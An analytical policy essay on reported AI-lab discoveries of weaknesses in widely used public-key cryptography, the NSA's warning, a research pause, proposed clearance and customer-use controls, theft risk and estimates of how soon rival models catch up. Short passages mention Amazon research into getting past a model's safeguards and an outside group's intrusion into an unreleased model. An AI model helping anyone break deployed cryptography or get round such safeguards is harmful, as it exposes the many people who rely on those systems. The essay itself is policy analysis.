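The effect on migration plans is easier to see. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March Google had recommended finishing the move to post-quantum systems by 2029, a year before the date most organisations were using. In June, President Trump had ordered government agencies to convert their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures, and everything else by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have now brought their migration forward from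 "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for websites with digital signatures, and a browser trusts every authority on its list. An attacker who could forge one authority's signature could impersonate almost any site, so browser makers can't safely leave even a few old keys in place.

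These decisions are better evidence than the statements, because moving a migration forward by years is expensive and Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found. But a company that wanted to seem to have a dangerous secret could announce an early date and quietly miss it, so the evidence will be stronger if the two companies meet their dates.

Many websites had already made part of the change. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually in a hybrid with an elliptic curve, so attackers who record that traffic should not be able to read it later even if they can break the curve. Signatures are further behind. The NSA warned that some devices check signatures in built-in hardware, which their owners may have to replace.

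Soghoian worries most that people will do all this too fast. He compares it to fixing software that stored years as two digits before 2000, but without the years of planning and testing that programmers had then. A rushed change costs more and can take important systems offline, and he cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of what network changes can do. Even Valsorda, who wanted a quick move, noted that flaws letting an attacker run programs on someone else's machine might still matter more than cryptography, and for most companies they probably do. Bellovin pointed out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't mind who reads his Amazon purchases in 2101.

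*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but said businesses should still move quickly.

### Reasons for silence, and complaints about it

Anthropic and OpenAI defend the research itself by arguing that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. They say they test unreleased models to learn what the models can do, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this work, and quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

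They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, and consulted closely with the government in deciding what to disclose and when. They have tightened security around their most capable models and begun strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. By the end of November OpenAI had also told its researchers to avoid such work.

The case for withholding the method is strong if the attack is close to practical. Much of the internet relies on 256-bit curves, and even Google will not remove P-256 from its list of trusted authorities until March. Anyone who had the attack before then could use it against systems whose owners had no time to replace them. The two companies also say they found weaknesses "separately". If they found the same one, one laboratory has already independently rediscovered another's finding within months,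 even though only a handful of laboratories were involved. That would be a good reason to warn defenders early and to doubt that the secret will last.

Soghoian objects that the people best placed to explain the danger are silent, though he does not ask them to reveal the attack. NIST, which owns the civilian standards, published one short statement late in the day and did not link to it from its home page. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Academic cryptographers said almost nothing about the withheld findings. Soghoian understands that those who know the findings are sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who talks risks losing access to the biggest event in their field. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST in charge of the public explanation.

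His proposal would help only if the cryptographers could say something useful without revealing more than the NSA had already revealed, and they probably could. By December 3 most specialists suspected P-256, so confirming that RSA was unaffected, or that an attack would cost millions of dollars, would have given a foreign intelligence service fairly little new information but helped a hospital administrator greatly in deciding how quickly to move.

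People also complained about vague hints. Mowshowitz writes that the internet disliked the "vaguepost kings", his name for people who hint at secret news without explaining it, and he agrees that the communication was not ideal. Prince's post is the clearest example. It may have persuaded some companies to act that would have ignored a dry government notice, but readers couldn't tell which parts came from the briefing and which were general caution. Elon Musk added to the confusion when he issued a warning just after midnight on December 3 and wrote a day later that there was "no immediate risk".

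False stories spread easily in these conditions. On December 4 the investor Martin Shkreli claimed, as a provocation, that there was a proof of "P = BQP", which would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including the ones behind RSA and elliptic curves. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, flatly denied it. The denial was useful, but if OpenAI denies false rumours about its research and stays silent about true ones, people can learn what is true by inventing rumours and seeing which ones it denies.

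### One result published, one withheld

The lattice papers and the withheld findings are almost a natural experiment. In both cases, unreleased models attacked public-key cryptography, and Anthropic told the US government before the public. The company published the lattice results in full but withheld the other findings.

Publication ended the uncertainty about the lattice attack within hours. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, but by the day after publication reporters could explain what the attack did and quote a panel on why it was harmless. Some security experts still complained about the attention it got, since quantum computers are years away from practical use. By contrast, three days after the NSA's notice, specialists were still arguing about which system had a weakness, how bad it was and whether RSA was safe.

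The withheld findings had a much larger effect than the lattice papers on defenders, who set new deadlines within days. This was partly because the withheld findings gave them more reason to act. The lattice papers required no urgent action and could even have discouraged people from adopting the new standards. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA recommended those standards, because he thought newer systems would be more vulnerable to AI. Hybrids are a sensible response to both announcements.

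The comparison can't show that Anthropic should have published both. It could safely publish the lattice attack because nobody can run it, and it could publish the attack on HAWK because HAWK was not yet in use. Readers who know this can infer from the company's decision to withhold the secret findings that they are probably more dangerous than anything it has published about cryptography, or at least that Anthropic and the government think they might become so.

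## The research pause and proposed controls on AI cryptography

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses in December 2026, they had reportedly stopped looking for more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces this to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

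### Who says the research stopped

Nearly everything the public knows about the pause comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

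On December 6, Reuters reported that Google had also paused, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all paused at the NSA's request, and that Google's research had effectively come to a standstill in November. Only one source gave a date for Anthropic, saying it had been in a "holding pattern" since October. The story gives no starting date for OpenAI, although The Information had reported on November 30 that OpenAI had recently paused.

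VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. The two reports may not conflict, because a "holding pattern" allows some work to continue, perhaps by the small team that the Times described.

No company has confirmed the pause. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement of December 5, which doesn't mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest when he said on a podcast that the government had correctly decided that it should control how code-breaking research is done and "who sees what when". His remarks fit the anonymous accounts, so a substantial pause is likely, but the evidence for its dates comes from one or two people.

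Soghoian writes that the NSA shut the research down, whereas Reuters describes a request. A company could challenge an order in court, but not a request. Xerox withheld Merkle's paper in 1989 without an order, so Merkle had nothing to appeal. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, a laboratory with a model awaiting review had good reason to agree to whatever the agency asked.

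### The proposed rules and the powers behind them

The NSA has sent the companies proposed rules for future research, according to Reuters's two sources. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA might see significant code-breaking findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

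Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, asks whether the enforcer would be the NSA, which much of the industry distrusts, or a more conventional regulator. Their scope may matter even more, because many university researchers would be covered if the rules applied to anyone who uses AI to study ciphers, rather than only to three companies.

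None of the older powers fits well. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and a laboratory that wants to keep an attack secret has no reason to file one. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the laboratories paid for this research themselves. If the NSA contracted a laboratory to do the work, however, it could demand clearances and classify the results. Private employees usually need clearances because of such contracts. Leonard Adleman foresaw this kind of control in 1980, when he objected to the NSA funding his research.

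Export controls are the other candidate, and the Commerce Department imposed them on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, recounts that the controls cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the department lifted them three weeks later. The dispute involved research by Amazon into getting past Fable's safeguards. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert argued that there was no evidence Amazon had got Fable to do anything that other public models couldn't. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Chinese laboratories released comparable models within days of the ban, and reports doubts that rules designed for exported goods cover software that customers use remotely.

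Export controls fit an unpublished attack better than a hosted model, because the attack is technical information that one person can hand to another. The exemption for published information, which John Gilmore relied on in 1989, would not cover it. The government might therefore be able to stop a laboratory from sharing a withheld attack with its foreign staff. The encryption cases of the 1990s would not clearly protect the laboratory, since they left the question of licensing open.

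### How the rules differ from earlier ones

The clearance rule would leave judgements about dangerous research to a small approved group, much as the government cleared a few experts to examine Skipjack in private in 1993. Signal's *NDSS Keynote* describes an earlier period, before the 1970s, when the government's near-monopoly on encryption held back academic research. Hellman and his students were able to work outside that monopoly because they needed neither permission nor special equipment. A cryptographer at an AI laboratory, however, needs access to the company's unreleased model. Without a clearance, she could still study ciphers, but she couldn't use the model that found the weaknesses.

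Many of these experts are not American, so the laboratories would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict the research to American staff. One of Reuters's sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. Foreign citizenship was the official reason for releasing Shamir and his colleagues from a secrecy order in 1987, but it would count against people like them under the new proposal.

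Giving the NSA a first look at AI companies' findings would resemble the voluntary review of academic papers in the 1980s, which missed early drafts and foreign work. Because a few companies now do the most advanced work, the NSA could see nearly all the important American findings, possibly including failed attempts. These findings would also be more useful to the agency than the academic papers, most of which were harmless, because a laboratory may now find an attack on a working system that the NSA doesn't already have.

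The agency could use such an attack for spying before it told anyone to fix the weakness. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can tell whether the NSA's "sword or the shield" is in charge (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). In this case the NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Outsiders can't measure how long it waited because the companies have withheld the dates of their discoveries. A deadline for warning defenders would limit the danger, as would giving each finding to a civilian agency on the day the NSA receives it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues more generally for dividing such powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, with a role for the legislature and outside groups.

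Limits on customers resemble the 40-bit export rule, whose effects lasted until 2015. A limit on a hosted model should have less lasting effects, because the company can change it for everyone in an afternoon. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun adding such safeguards to both their internal and commercial models.

Deciding which requests to block is difficult. Altman pointed out on the podcast (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*) that designers of a new algorithm have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older algorithms. A model blocked from looking for attacks is therefore little help to anyone building a replacement. The export rule never had this problem, because a company could sell 40-bit software abroad and still design better ciphers at home.

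### Theft

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, given how easily an online group got into Mythos Preview. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a December Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state hackers.

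The best argument for stopping the research, and not just its publication, is that nobody can steal an attack that doesn't exist yet. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs, does not answer this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down discovery. She argues that cryptography became strong through open scrutiny, that neither national borders nor a handful of laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries, and that adversaries will make similar ones anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, although her argument doesn't depend on that interest. But her distinction between discovery and disclosure works only if the laboratories can keep a discovery secret. If a spy can copy an attack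 a week after it is found, finding it early also gives it to the adversary sooner.

The pause protects much less against a thief who takes the model. Mowshowitz observes that the laboratories spent very little effort on encryption compared with their models in general. A state that stole the weights and had enough computers could do the cryptographic research itself, perhaps as cheaply as Anthropic found the HAWK attack. So the pause is most useful against a spy who can copy a few pages of mathematics but can't steal or run a frontier model, and a government would get more protection from guarding the weights than from pausing this research.

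### How far behind the rivals are

A pause could also give defenders time to replace weak systems, but only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Mowshowitz disagrees, and says that governments have restricted mathematics for decades. The history partly supports both views. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the open literature for about 16 years, but few people were looking for it, and the government hadn't announced that there was something to find.

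How long foreigners will need depends on how far behind their models are. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3) from general benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, estimates the gap in hacking ability. Mowshowitz and Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor he quotes, offered personal guesses. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a follower has to match the American models of October 2026, when Anthropic's pause reportedly began.

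| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag | Follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, with the best public closed models | About 3 months | January 2027 |
| A source quoted by Reuters | Chinese with American models, citing unnamed estimates | 90 days | January 2027 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | April or May 2027 |
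| Carter | Chinese open-weight models with American laboratories | 6 to 9 months | April to July 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | About 12 months | October 2027 |

None of these figures measures skill at breaking ciphers. Raschka's comes from general tests, and Epoch AI's comes from attacks on software, which require different skills from finding a shortcut in the mathematics of a curve. Raschka also compared models that the public can use, while Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased ones. The true lag is therefore probably his three months plus the time the laboratories had already held those models without releasing them.

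If followers are three months behind, the pause loses more than it gains. They would catch up in January, before Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, about two-thirds of the lead it could have used to find weaknesses first and warn people. With Epoch AI's figure, those two months are less than a third of the lead, and followers would catch up after Chrome's change but before Anthropic and OpenAI's own mid-2027 deadline for finishing their migration. Even a 12-month lag would end years before the government's deadlines of 2030 and 2031. Mowshowitz thinks a pause by the top three laboratories gains between a few months and a year or two, so it can help the quickest defenders but not the slow ones.

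Even if a model can find an attack, someone still has to give it the right problem. Followers may take longer than these dates suggest if they don't look for an attack, though the government's warning has given them a strong reason to look.

### What two separate discoveries suggest

Anthropic and OpenAI's separate discoveries are the most direct evidence of how hard such findings are to repeat. If both found the same weakness, one company has already repeated the other's discovery. If they found different ones, these models can find more weaknesses in cryptography than either company did, and a third laboratory might find another. Both possibilities weaken the case for a policy that depends on nobody else finding a weakness.

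The evidence is limited because the two companies are unusually alike. They have models of similar strength, and both could read Anthropic's account of the HAWK attack in July. Their agreement is better evidence of what Google might find than of what a laboratory a year behind might find.

The government has seen both companies' results, so it can estimate how many weaknesses neither company found. It can use the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, which is to mark one catch and count the marked fish in a second. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic found four weaknesses and OpenAI found five, with two on both lists. The estimate would be 4 × 5 ÷ 2, or ten weaknesses. The companies would have found seven of them, and three would remain for others to find. Similar models tend to find the same easy weaknesses, so the real total would probably be higher.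 This comparison is a good use of a first look, and it doesn't require the NSA to keep anything from defenders for long.

### The backlog

The laboratories have paused one kind of research while their models keep improving at general mathematics. Mowshowitz argues that this builds up an "overhang", a stock of discoveries that become easier to make the longer they are delayed. Suppose the laboratories would have found one serious weakness every two months. After a year's pause, six would remain undiscovered, and a stronger model might find them all within weeks. Defenders would then have to repair six weaknesses at once instead of one at a time. Open-source volunteers have already struggled with a sudden pile of reports about the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

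The backlog matters less for systems that are about to be abandoned. If everybody had replaced P-256, six new attacks on it would harm only people whose old messages someone had recorded. But the reports describe a halt to cryptographic research in general, which would also stop the laboratories from testing the post-quantum systems that everyone is moving to. An undiscovered flaw in those systems would become more expensive to repair as more organisations migrated. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards competition after Anthropic's attack. Because the attack came early, nobody had to remove HAWK from working systems.

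Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He cites Clipper and Dual_EC as warnings. Those precedents are good reasons to distrust the NSA's assurances, but in both cases the government was promoting its own flawed system rather than delaying research into other people's. The backlog supports his conclusion better than these precedents do.

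Altman's point about the government's authority is compatible with Castro's conclusion. Mowshowitz also wants the government to decide, because somebody has to and he thinks it is by far the best equipped. That settles who should decide, but officials could use the same authority to order more testing under tight security. They also have less claim to deference while they act in secret, since voters can't judge a policy they learn about from leaks.

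The pause immediately hurts anyone who relies on RSA as a stopgap. If the reports are right, the three companies with the best models have stopped testing whether RSA is secure enough to rely on.
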